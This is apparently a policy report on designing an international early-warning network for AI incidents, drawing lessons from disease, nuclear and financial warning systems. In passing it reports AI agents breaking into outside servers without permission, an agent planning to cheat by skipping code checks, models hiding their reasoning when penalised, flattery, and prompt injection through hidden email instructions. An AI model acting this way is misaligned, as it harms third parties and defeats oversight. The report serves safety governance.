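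Russia's weather service confirmed high readings nearby, but the state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied that any of its plants was responsible. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of an event that could explain the measurements. No state has claimed the source.

Monitors detected the cloud without help from the state responsible, and scientists could narrow down its origin from thousands of kilometres away. But the 1986 convention gave nobody the power to inspect the plant. The state may not even have broken the convention by staying silent. If officials at the source expected the cloud to be harmless once it crossed the border, they could argue that it had no safety significance for another country, and nobody else had the data to judge that in time.

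An AI developer can make the same argument about a break-in. Google, for example, could cite its claim that Gemini's break-in did no harm. If the duty to report depends on the developer's own estimate of the harm, the developer has a defensible reason not to report.

### The silent stations of 2019

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations, though the treaty is not yet in force. Some stations record ground shaking, underwater sound, or sound too low for people to hear, and others collect radioactive particles or gases from the air. Combining these methods makes a nuclear explosion difficult to hide, because a test deep underground may leak little radiation but still shakes the ground.

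On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test site near the village of Nyonoksa killed at least five people. Stations in the treaty's network recorded the blast. Two days later, two Russian stations that measure radioactive particles stopped sending data, and two more stopped soon after. The operators of the first two reported communications problems, while a Russian official said sending the data was voluntary.

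Such silence is suspicious because these stations normally report every day. If each station failed on 5 percent of days, a figure invented for illustration, and the failures were independent, the chance that four particular stations would fail together is

$$0.05^4 = 0.00000625$$

or 1 in 160,000. A shared network fault would make the coincidence much more likely, so the calculation can't prove that anyone switched them off. It does explain why the gap attracted attention at once.

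A network could also ask AI developers for a short, regular report of how many agent runs they had monitored and how many alerts they had investigated. A missing report would stand out, as the missing Russian data did. A developer could still send false numbers, but the lie would be in writing, and an auditor could check the numbers against the developer's logs.

### What carries over to AI

| Feature | Disease | Nuclear accidents | AI incidents |
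|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point | Open at all times in each state | National authorities and the IAEA | Carries over easily |
| Events that always require a report | Four diseases | Accidents with significant effects abroad | Carries over for events that are easy to recognise |
| Unofficial sources | WHO can use them and question the state | Foreign monitors can detect a release | Carries over if victims or outsiders notice |
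| Physical evidence | Patients and samples | Radiation that crosses borders | Mostly digital records in private hands |
| Who must report | States | States | Companies would have to tell their states first |
| How the danger spreads | From host to host | Through air and water, while it decays | By copying, with no loss of strength |

Contact points are the easiest part of these systems to copy. In the Medicare case, both the phone line and the duty to inform the rest of the government would have helped, because Australian offices were also slow to pass the news to each other.

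An always-notify list works when people can recognise the event without much debate. A laboratory can identify smallpox, and a developer that finds its model's parameters on a stranger's server can recognise a theft. "Loss of control" would be harder to put on such a list, because two engineers can read the same logs and disagree about whether an agent was out of control.

WHO can act on unofficial reports. A common body with a similar power would have helped in the Hugging Face case, because it could have asked the US government about the company's public post and given it 24 hours to reply. In the Medicare case, the body would have had no unofficial report to act on, because nobody outside OpenAI had noticed anything.

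AI incidents differ from nuclear accidents most in how hard they can be for outsiders to detect. Swedish instruments picked up radiation from Chernobyl without the Soviet government's cooperation. An AI agent that breaks into a server usually leaves traces only on that server and in the developer's logs, and the victim may not look. If a model behaves dangerously inside its developer's own systems, outsiders may have nothing to measure. An AI warning network would therefore depend on company records far more than the nuclear system depends on reports from power plants.

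Both systems also place their duties on states, which have direct authority over most hospitals and reactors. AI incidents happen mainly at private companies. If the United States joined a treaty requiring it to notify other countries within 24 hours of assessing an AI incident, then without a federal law requiring developers to report, a company could stay silent. The government would have nothing to assess and would still be complying with the treaty. WHO's regulations partly address this problem for disease by requiring each state to build the capacity to detect outbreaks locally, which outside experts review. For AI, the local level is the developer, so the equivalent would be a domestic law requiring developers to report incidents.

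An AI model is more like a virus than a radioactive cloud because it can be copied. Ruthenium-106 loses half of its radioactivity in about a year and thins out as it travels. A stolen model works as well on the hundredth computer as on the first, and someone can copy it in hours. Once someone has, a warning to the country of origin can't contain the model, so the network has to warn the people the model might harm next, as health authorities do with a virus.

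A model that exists only on its developer's servers is easier to stop than any disease, because the developer can shut down every copy at once. The most urgent message is therefore to the developer, and it may not need to cross a border or wait for a minister's approval. WHO's regulations have no equivalent, because no government or company can stop every copy of a virus at once.

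## What would a network need to see, and who holds the data?

No single party holds all the information a warning network would need about an AI incident. The developer usually has the earliest and most detailed records, the victim has the best evidence of harm, and several companies in between each see part of what happened. Public databases contain only what reached the press or somebody chose to submit, so they suit research better than warning.

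### From the developer's logs to the newspaper

A frontier developer can record the instructions its model receives, the actions it takes and often its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts. These records can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a test in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained its plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. It also cites evidence that penalising such thoughts in training can lead a model to hide what it is doing, so an innocent chain of thought is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Logs exist within seconds, but they help only once someone searches them, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest break-in of 2026. The logs also don't show what happens after the model's output leaves the developer's systems.

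Cloud and compute providers know who rented a machine, how heavily the customer uses it and which addresses it contacts, and they can switch it off within minutes. But they normally don't inspect what a customer runs, and an agent that tries thousands of passwords can look like any other automated program. A provider may investigate only after a victim complains. It can't see an agent running on the customer's own hardware.

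A deployer, the business or person who puts the model to work, knows what the agent was supposed to do and what it had access to. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that changed the system on a user's computer until the machine no longer worked. The user could see the damage immediately, while the developer might have seen only a series of ordinary commands. But a deployer can't easily tell whether the same fault affects other customers.

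A victim's security team has the intruder's IP address, the times of the attack and a list of what was taken. It may notice the attack within days, as Hugging Face did, or never, as in the Medicare case. Even a good team may not learn that an AI model was involved, or whose model it was.

Outside evaluators can find a dangerous ability before release, earlier than any victim could, but they see only what they test and what the developer lets them examine. Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, told a summit in New Delhi that testers can't reliably predict most of the worrying incidents before a system is in use, according to Business Standard (2026).

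Whistleblowers can reveal what no log contains, such as a manager's decision not to report an incident. They may speak up within a day or after several years, and each may know only part of what happened. The Future Society recommends that lawmakers void confidentiality agreements that companies use to stop staff from reporting AI hazards to the authorities.

The press is usually the last to learn of an incident, though it was quick with Grok because anyone could see the images. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue goals their users did not set, argues that news coverage favours new and emotive stories with measurable harm. An agent that deceives its user about a piece of code is unlikely to make the news. Reports also lag events by days to months, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

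### How the two main databases are built

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor starts with a commercial news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. According to the OECD, a small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident is relabelled a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as describing a hazard. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the summary and fill in details such as the severity and the country.

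The OECD does not check the news stories independently. Its description of the method gives two different averages for the number of incidents and hazards the monitor records each day, about 10 and about 30. The monitor is likely to record articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event, so a lawsuit filed months after an accident could look like a second accident.

The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit a case, and the database encourages people to do so when in doubt. Editors then decide whether there was a specific event, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and whether it went beyond ordinary inconvenience. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to keep reports and incidents separate. Ten articles and a lawsuit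 about one robotaxi crash count as eleven reports but one incident. In October 2025, the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports.

The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. They also normally exclude errors confined to tests and cases where a built-in safeguard stopped the system as designed. These rules keep the archive manageable, but they leave out many of the early signs that would be most useful to a warning network.

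### Why the counts measure neither frequency nor cause

Reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total, as Booth (2026) reported in TIME magazine. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page describes the growth as exponential. It doesn't follow that AI systems are becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things, which can be written as

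$$N = E \times h \times q$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded incidents, $E$ is how much people use the systems, $h$ is the harm per use, and $q$ is the share of harmful events that someone records.

Suppose people use a chatbot 100 million times in a year, one use in 100,000 does harm, and 2 percent of the harmful cases reach a database. The database gains 20 incidents. The next year, use doubles, the developer cuts the harm per use by a quarter, and more press attention raises the recorded share to 3 percent. The database now gains 45 incidents. The public has reason to care about the trend, because total harm has grown from 1,000 cases to 1,500. But a regulator would be wrong to conclude that the chatbot had become more than twice as dangerous, because each use is safer than before.

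Mengesha and colleagues tried to count how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, among American users who had asked for support. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Their estimate of the cases behind those entries rose from two for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Six of the 2025 entries concern individual people and three describe safety tests, so almost the whole estimate must come from the other three, which each cover many people. One of those three is based on an OpenAI statement about its users. If OpenAI had not published it, the estimate might have been far lower, even though the harm would have been the same.

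The errors push incident counts in different directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, notes that public attention increases the number of reports, but that journalists may lose interest as AI becomes routine. It adds that a developer's own figures rise when it spends more on detection. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gets its largest block of records from a single research site. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with American companies' filings to investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent. That could be because OpenAI's products are dangerous, or just because it is famous and has a huge number of users. A network that ranked developers by incident count would penalise those that look hardest for problems.

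News reports contain even less information about causes. Marko Grobelnik, who co-chaired the OECD's expert group on AI incidents, said at the New Delhi summit that "we don't have any notion of causality", Business Standard reported. Sometimes the developer doesn't know the cause either. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. A journalist could have described the flattery accurately but had no way to discover that this combination of changes may have caused it.

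The databases can still help a network prepare. Grobelnik said that incidents spike before elections, so contact points could arrange extra staff for those weeks. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks which ones are gaining attention. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals if the biases stay roughly constant. The biases probably did not stay constant in a period when one hacking case led half the industry to search its logs.

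### What a usable report contains

Perset and colleagues chose the OECD form's 29 fields from 88 candidates in four existing systems, one of which tracks product recalls. The table groups all 29 by the question each helps a responder answer and adds what the form lacks.

| Question | Required fields | Optional fields | What a responder also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Title, description, supporting material | Date, country | Exact times of each action |
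| How bad is it? | Severity, type of harm | Amount of harm, people affected, effect on rights, OECD principles involved, critical infrastructure | Whether the harm is spreading |
| Which system was it? | None | Name and version, developer or deployer, role of the model, role of training data, usage rights, task | Standing instructions and later modifications |
| What part did AI play? | Link between the system and the incident | Wrongful use, interaction of several systems, level of autonomy | Permissions, tools and activity records |
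| Who else is at risk? | None | Industry, business function, breadth of deployment | Other users of the same version |
| What has anyone done? | None | Actions taken, steps to reproduce, other information | Whether the system is still running, and who can stop it |
| Whom can we call? | Details of the person reporting | None | A number that someone answers at night |

A person could complete all seven required fields without naming the AI system. That is reasonable for a member of the public who doesn't know which model a scammer used, but a warning without a system name gives other countries little to act on.

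Even the model's name and version may not be enough to explain an incident. In May 2025, somebody at xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A responder who checked only the version of the underlying model could have missed the cause.

An AI agent's permissions often determine how much damage a fault can do. Researchers extracted sensitive information from Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent, without the user's knowledge, by sending an email with hidden instructions. A hospital told only that "Copilot leaked data" would not know whether to wait for a new model, filter its email or cut off the agent's access to patient files. If the report also listed what the agent could read and where it could send information, the hospital could remove the dangerous combination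 of permissions the same afternoon.

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the agent's activity record, which is the sequence of what it read, decided and did, along with documentation of the system and information about its tools. They separate what belongs in the incident report from what developers and deployers should keep and provide on request. That division would save time in an early-warning network, because the first message could identify only the system, its permissions, the address it attacked from and whether it was still running. The full logs could follow once the attack had stopped.

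The OECD form's field for actions taken comes closest to recording whether a system is still running, since "ceasing" is one of the choices. But the field is optional, so a blank could mean either that the system is still running or that the person reporting skipped the field.

### A French firm, a server in Abu Dhabi and a Korean model

In a hypothetical case, a freight company in Lille discovers that an intruder has copied 4,000 customer contracts. The intruder was an AI agent running on a rented server in Abu Dhabi. A market-research firm in Dubai had set up the agent to collect freight prices, and at each step the agent called a South Korean developer's model over the internet.

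| Fact | Who holds it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruder copied, when, and from which address | Freight company | France |
| Who rents the server, and whether it is still running | Cloud provider | United Arab Emirates |
| What the agent was told to do, and which tools and passwords it had | Market-research firm | United Arab Emirates |
| What the agent read and wrote at each step, and which model version it used | Developer, perhaps also the market-research firm | South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
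| Whether other customers' agents have behaved the same way | Developer | South Korea |
| Which other companies the agent attacked | Cloud provider in part, otherwise the victims | Several countries |

The French authorities can see only the first row, which fits three explanations. The research firm may have ordered the theft, a web page with hidden instructions may have hijacked the agent, or the agent may have broken in on its own because the contracts contained the prices it was looking for. The firm's instructions would help test the first explanation, though the firm has a motive to alter them. The developer's record of what the agent read would test the second. If neither explains the break-in, the third becomes more likely, and other customers of the same model need a warning.

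Investigators would normally trace the address to the cloud provider, ask the provider for the name of the research firm, and then ask the firm for the name of the developer. The provider may need a court order before it names the firm. If each of these three steps takes two days, the French authorities reach the developer on the sixth day.

A network could skip most of the chain. The agent contacted the model from the same server that attacked the freight company, so the developer's connection records contain that server's address. If the French contact point sent the address and the times to all frontier developers at once, the Korean developer could find the account and suspend it within hours. This would fail if the agent had sent its requests through another machine. Every developer would also learn that the freight company's network had a problem, unless the message left out the company's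 name, which the search doesn't require.

The cloud provider should also get a request on the first day to preserve a copy of the server. If the research firm deletes the server first, the records in Dubai could disappear with it.

### Open-weight models

If the agent in Abu Dhabi had used an open-weight model, the developer's rows in the table would be empty, because the model would run on the rented server itself. It might even be impossible to identify the model, because anyone can modify an open-weight model, remove its safety training and rename it.

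Some parties could still see part of the attack. The cloud provider would host the server, and a platform such as Hugging Face could count the model's downloads but not see what people did with it. If the operator used its own computers, only the victims would have evidence. A network that covers open-weight models therefore needs victims and cloud providers as members, and its warnings have to describe the attack well enough for a target to recognise it.

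Openness does make it easier to investigate incidents. Once someone has identified the model, any AI security institute can run its own copy and try to reproduce the behaviour without asking the developer for access. With a closed model, an investigator depends on the developer, which may have changed or withdrawn that version since the incident.

### Internal use, military systems and slow harms

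If a model misbehaves during internal use before its release, customers and outside victims are unlikely to notice. Similarly, only OpenAI's staff could see the early signs of the Hugging Face attack. The Future Society recommends that governments require developers to document internal use of the most powerful systems and make those records available to regulators in confidence. Until governments do so, a network would learn of such events from the developer or a whistleblower.

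Military systems are even harder to monitor, because both the logs and the existence of the system may be secret. Suppose an army's AI supply agent, built on a commercial model, breaks into the computers of a civilian port in a neighbouring country. The port can report a break-in, but the model's developer may have no logs if the army runs its copy on a closed network. The defence ministry could report the model version and the fault without revealing what the agent was doing for the army. If the ministry chose not to report, nobody else could tell unless the port traced the attack.

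Some harms never produce an event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 cases involving children, says its sources probably undercount dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and lasting emotional problems. None of its cases contains a child's own account. The AI Incident Database's rules also make these harms less likely to be counted as incidents, because editors file a study of a general pattern as an "issue" if it doesn't identify particular cases.

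Suppose that an update to a chatbot with 100 million users raises the share who become dependent on it from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. That is 20,000 more people, but each family and each doctor sees one person with a problem that existed before the update. Even the developer needs a lot of data to notice. If it examines 100,000 users before the update and another 100,000 afterwards, it can expect about 100 cases and then 120. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such samples by about

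$$\sqrt{100 + 120} \approx 15$$

so an increase of 20 proves little. With a million users in each sample, the expected increase is 200 and the typical chance variation about 47, which makes the change hard to miss. Few parties besides the developer have samples of that size.

For such harms, a network would need developers to report rates regularly instead of reporting individual incidents. Mengesha and colleagues suggest defining each rate by the group at risk, what exposes it, the harmful event and the period, and tracking exposure and harm separately. They give no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Health services could be a second source. The Future Society proposes adding standard codes for AI to existing public health reporting, so that thousands of separate consultations could show up as a trend, though doctors would still have to ask patients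 about chatbots.

### Privacy and secrecy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and a network that collected conversations would give several governments access to them. This is a serious objection to sharing user logs in bulk, but a warning rarely requires that. In the Lille case, the first message contains an address and some times. A developer can search its own logs for a match and pass on only the relevant part, with names removed. For slow harms, it can send totals instead.

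How long companies should keep logs is harder to settle. Deleting conversations quickly protects users, but it also destroys evidence. If Anthropic had deleted its test records after 30 days, it could not have found its April break-in in July. Those records came from tests, not private conversations, so a developer could keep test logs for years and user logs for a much shorter time. But test logs can also contain personal data, since Claude reached a real company's database during those tests.

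Companies also worry about trade secrets, because a full activity record could show competitors how an agent works. They may fear that exchanging sensitive information with rivals would break competition law. The Future Society suggests legal protection for sharing safety information, and a trusted intermediary to collect reports from companies and governments and distribute them in anonymous or combined form. Banks and power companies already share information about cyberattacks through similar bodies.

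Anonymity works less well when there are so few frontier developers. If a report describes an agent that escaped from a large cyber test, people in the industry may guess whose it was. Removing the developer's name can also make a warning useless, because a hospital has to know which product to disconnect. The intermediary could name the product when customers need to act, and leave the name out when the report is only meant to help other developers learn from the failure.

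## When should it raise the alarm, and what does financial early warning show about false alarms?

A network should raise the alarm immediately for a few events that are dangerous before anyone is hurt, such as the theft of a powerful model. It should judge other incidents by how severe they are and whether other countries need to act. Gomez and colleagues have proposed the most detailed criteria for this, but the only test so far is their own, on ten incidents. Economists have tried to predict financial crises for decades and have found that when crises are rare, even a good indicator can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

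### Eight questions in order

Gomez and colleagues collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields, and reduced them to eight. An official works through them in order until one settles the case.

1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? If not, discard it. If the evidence is too thin to tell, keep the case open and look for more.
2. Do the rules cover this system? If they exclude it, for example because it is military, discard the incident.
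3. Did a model give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken a dangerous model's parameters? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down? If the answer to any of these is yes, escalate at once, even if nobody has been harmed.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
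5. Has the harm reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has the incident harmed people in two or more countries, or is harm spreading across borders in a way that is permanent or that other countries must help to contain? If so, escalate. If it is spreading across borders without either complication, alert.
7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
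8. Was this a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure happen elsewhere? If so, alert. Otherwise, discard.

For question 4, the meaning of "recent" depends on the cause. Incidents count as related if they happen within about 30 days and share technology, such as a model. The limit is 60 days if they share a type of use, such as companion chatbots, and 90 days if different models behave in the same harmful way.

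Question 7 divides recovery into four stages: stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring it, and repairing the effects on society. If someone planted false articles for AI models to learn from, developers might block the websites within hours but have to retrain their models to remove the false information, and public trust could take years to recover. At each stage, officials estimate the share of the damage that is irreversible, using the worst plausible figure until they know more. They accept some false alarms because they can lower an estimate later, whereas a missed chance to respond is gone.

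The criteria leave out intent, because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours and it doesn't determine whether other countries need to act.

Question 5 is harder to defend. Suppose a hospital's own dosing software, which no other hospital uses, kills several patients. Under the longer version of Gomez and colleagues' paper, the deaths alone would be enough to escalate this internationally, but under the shorter version, severe harm must also spread across borders. The second rule makes more sense for a network whose members have limited time, as long as someone has checked that no other country uses the software.

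### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues checked whether the criteria would have triggered an escalation in each of ten documented incidents, at which question, and on what evidence. They then varied some details to see when the result would change.

The five escalated incidents were a state-linked spying campaign that used Claude, Grok's sexualised images, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and an effort to plant Russian propaganda in AI training data. Two others led to alerts. In one, researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. In the other, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The three discarded cases were an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure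 to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada.

The ricin case failed the first question. Indian authorities had disrupted the alleged plot in November 2025, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology. If investigators had found that a model helped him make ricin, the case would have escalated immediately under question 3. The result therefore depends on one fact, which could be in a chat history that only the police or the developer can read. Under the framework's rule for thin evidence, the case should probably have stayed open. Gomez and colleagues ask whether suspected weapons cases need a "hold for investigation" status, and the ricin case is a good reason to add one.

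An exercise like this helps find questions that don't work. For example, the severity scale measures tangible damage and has no good way to record distress or loss of dignity. The Grok images scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add these up, and it rates images of children no higher than images of adults. The exercise also exposed missing data. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* points out that some influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and that intelligence agencies and journalists found them instead.

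The exercise can't show how often the criteria would be right. The team designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and most of the incidents were already well known. They didn't include a sample of ordinary events that should cause no alarm, so they couldn't estimate how often false alarms would occur. Two of the five escalations also overlap, because the planted propaganda was part of the influence campaign. Even if all ten results were correct, that would be limited evidence, because a framework that gets a quarter of cases wrong would still get ten in a row right about 6 percent of the time.

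Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently, and their own accounts differ. In the short version of the paper, the spying campaign escalates immediately, while in the long version's detailed table it passes question 3 and escalates for severity. For the Grok images, the deciding factor is the severity question in one passage and the spread across borders in another. Each case has the same outcome in both accounts, but officials in two countries who reason differently could easily reach different outcomes in a closer case.

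### The Medicare portal as a worked example

Nobody has published an assessment of the Medicare break-in under these criteria. The table gives one possible reading, based on what OpenAI and the Australian government have disclosed.

| Question | Likely answer | What is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | Yes, an AI agent entered the portal | Very little |
| 2. Scope | Covered, as a civilian system | Very little |
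| 3. Immediate triggers | No, OpenAI could have stopped the agent | OpenAI didn't know about the access at the time, so it may not have had a confirmed ability to intervene. If it didn't, escalate |
| 4. Shared root cause | Probably not, since this agent was doing research and the Hugging Face agents were cheating on a test | Both cases involved OpenAI agents entering outside systems without permission, 23 days apart |
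| 5. Severe harm | No, officials rated the impact as low | Whether reading program files counts as harm at all |
| 6. Spread across borders | No, one country was affected and the agent had finished | If the case is combined with Hugging Face and both count as harm, two countries were affected. If so, escalate |
| 7. Permanent harm with effects abroad | No | Very little |
| 8. Severe near miss | Yes, so alert | Whether the agent could have gone on to reach patient records. If it couldn't, discard |

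The most likely result is an alert, but reasonable officials could also decide to escalate or discard the case. Most of the disagreement comes from judging what it means to be able to intervene, what counts as the same root cause, and how bad the near miss could have become. A network could reduce this disagreement by publishing past decisions with reasons, so that officials can compare a new case with old ones.

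The example also shows a gap in question 6. Unless harm is still spreading, officials don't have to consider whether containment needs action in another country. Here the agent had finished, so they would skip that part. But the flaw remained open, and Australia couldn't repair it until an American company reported it. If the result were a discard, the criteria would call for no international message, and the victim might never find out. The duty to tell a victim should therefore be separate from the decision to alert other countries.

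### Lists, thresholds and tolerances

Question 3 works like the always-notify list for diseases. It is fast because nobody has to measure harm first. But officials could disagree about what counts as "expert" help with a weapon, and a list written for today's models will need regular review.

Fixed thresholds, such as SB 53's limits of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, are easier to check. But SB 53 applies its limits to each incident separately and has no rule for adding incidents together. If criminals used the same model for two cyberattacks in different cities, each causing $600 million in damage, neither would pass the $1 billion limit, although together they would. Gomez and colleagues also give the example of a data breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people but falls far below both limits.

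The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on computer failures at banks and other financial firms, uses several lower thresholds. A failure can count as major if it affects a critical service and crosses limits such as these:

- more than 10 percent of users or more than 100,000 clients affected;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- effects in at least two EU countries;
- a financial impact of more than €100,000.

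If a bank's payment system fails for 30 hours and 12 percent of its customers in France and Belgium can't pay, the failure crosses three of these limits, whatever it costs. DORA also requires firms to add together incidents with the same root cause over a rolling six-month window, which would catch a fault that keeps returning for an hour at a time.

DORA's approach would suit AI better than SB 53's limits, but its thresholds would need to change. DORA's threshold of 100,000 people is only 0.02 percent of the users of a chatbot with 500 million, so fairly small faults could trigger a report. An AI developer also often can't see whom its model harmed, whereas a bank can count its clients and its hours of downtime.

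None of these triggers works well for harm that never stops. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found that fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, but that the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. These harms cross borders every day, so question 6 would always lead to escalation, and officials would learn to ignore it.

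Gomez and colleagues propose using tolerances instead, which are agreed levels of harm, or agreed rates of increase, above which someone must act. Financial regulators already watch fraud losses this way, and the Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption would be intolerable. For AI, developers would first have to agree on categories, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things. They would then have to measure each category continuously, rather than in occasional studies, before anyone could set the limits.

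The limits also have to allow for chance. Suppose a network checks ten kinds of harm at five developers every week, which makes 2,600 checks a year. If it raises an alarm whenever a rate is at least two standard deviations above normal, chance alone will cause about 60 false alarms a year. A threshold of three standard deviations would reduce that to three or four, but the network would detect small increases later or miss them.

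The choice of baseline matters as much as the limit. If a harm grows by 3 percent every quarter and the network compares each quarter only with the previous one, a limit of 5 percent will never trigger an alarm, even though the harm will have grown by 43 percent after three years. A network should therefore also compare each result with a fixed starting point. Developers shouldn't choose that point by themselves, since they might treat the current level of harm as normal.

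### How finance watches for crises

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to countries in trouble, did not highlight the weaknesses that led to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Robinson (2014), in *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis*, a background paper for the IMF's own evaluation office, explains that staff hardly examined weaknesses in rich countries because they thought a crisis there was very unlikely. Departments also worked separately, and staff tended towards groupthink. Robinson doubts that missing data was the main reason for the failure, which suggests that better monitoring of AI may not be enough.

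In 2008 the G20 group of large economies asked the IMF to run a joint Early Warning Exercise with the body now called the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial regulators and central banks. Twice a year, the two institutions use economic analysis, market information and expert opinion to look for unlikely events that could do great damage. According to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023), they then present the findings to senior officials at the IMF and World Bank meetings, along with policies that could reduce the risk. The IMF designed the exercise to help prevent crises and limit their damage, not to predict when they will happen (IMF, 2010).

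Robinson reports that people who attend the presentations generally praise them highly, but few people attend and those who do tell their colleagues little, so many other senior policymakers don't know the results. By 2014, five IMF departments were running nine risk-assessment exercises, which produced more analysis than the IMF's own staff could easily absorb. Many national officials called the models a "black box". Brookings' *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise* argues that the IMF and FSB also haven't collaborated as fully as they could. An AI network could repeat the mistake of sharing results too narrowly if its warnings reached ministers but not the hospital staff who have to disconnect a system.

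### The signals method

Economists have also tried to produce alarms from statistics. Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart proposed the best-known method in *Leading indicators of currency crises* (1998). They monitor several economic indicators, such as exports and how far the exchange rate has moved from its trend. An indicator that crosses its threshold signals that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months. A more sensitive threshold catches more crises but gives more false alarms, so they look for thresholds that balance missed crises against false alarms.

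They compare indicators by the noise-to-signal ratio. Suppose that an indicator covers 100 periods, and that a crisis follows ten of them:

| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 18 |
| No alarm | 2 | 72 |

The indicator gives an alarm before 80 percent of the crises and in 20 percent of the calm periods. The ratio divides the second share by the first:

$$R = \frac{18/90}{8/10} = \frac{0.20}{0.80} = 0.25$$

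A useless indicator has a ratio of 1, because it gives alarms as often in calm periods as before crises. A ratio of 0.25 is much better than that. Yet only 8 of the 26 alarms, or 31 percent, come before a crisis. The reason is that there are nine times as many calm periods, so even a low rate of error produces many false alarms. If $\pi$ is the share of periods that a crisis follows, the chance that an alarm is right is

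$$P(\text{crisis} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)R}$$

With the same indicator and a crisis after only 1 percent of periods, about 4 percent of the alarms would be right.

A low ratio doesn't guarantee a useful warning system either. An indicator that gave two alarms, one before a crisis and one in a calm period, would have a ratio of about 0.11. It would look more than twice as good as the indicator in the table, but it would miss nine crises out of ten.

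Whether 31 percent is good enough depends on what people do after an alarm. In the example there are 18 false alarms for every 8 correct ones, so acting on all of them is worthwhile if a correct alarm does more than 2.25 times as much good as a false one does harm. Asking developers to search their logs for a server's address takes a few hours of work, so a network can tolerate many such false alarms. Telling hospitals to disconnect their scheduling software could delay treatment, so it requires much stronger evidence. People who have received many false alarms also respond more slowly to the next alarm.

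### How well the models did

The signals method did better than guessing, but not well enough to rely on. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work*, a Federal Reserve paper from 2000, found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* reports that her later work confirmed that the method could identify vulnerable countries, but that it gave many false alarms and couldn't predict exactly when a crisis would happen. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), two of whom were among the method's inventors, also expected in *Early Warning System* that predicting the timing would remain "an elusive task".

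Much of the work on financial early warning concerned emerging economies, but the crisis of 2007–08 started in the United States. The IMF's internal exercise for spotting vulnerable countries then covered only emerging markets. Later studies disagreed about whether the usual indicators could have identified the countries that suffered most. Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel found that most of the commonly cited causes didn't explain which countries the crisis hit. Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos found that one traditional indicator, the size of a country's foreign reserves, did help explain this. All four researchers used data from before the crisis, but they knew how it had ended.

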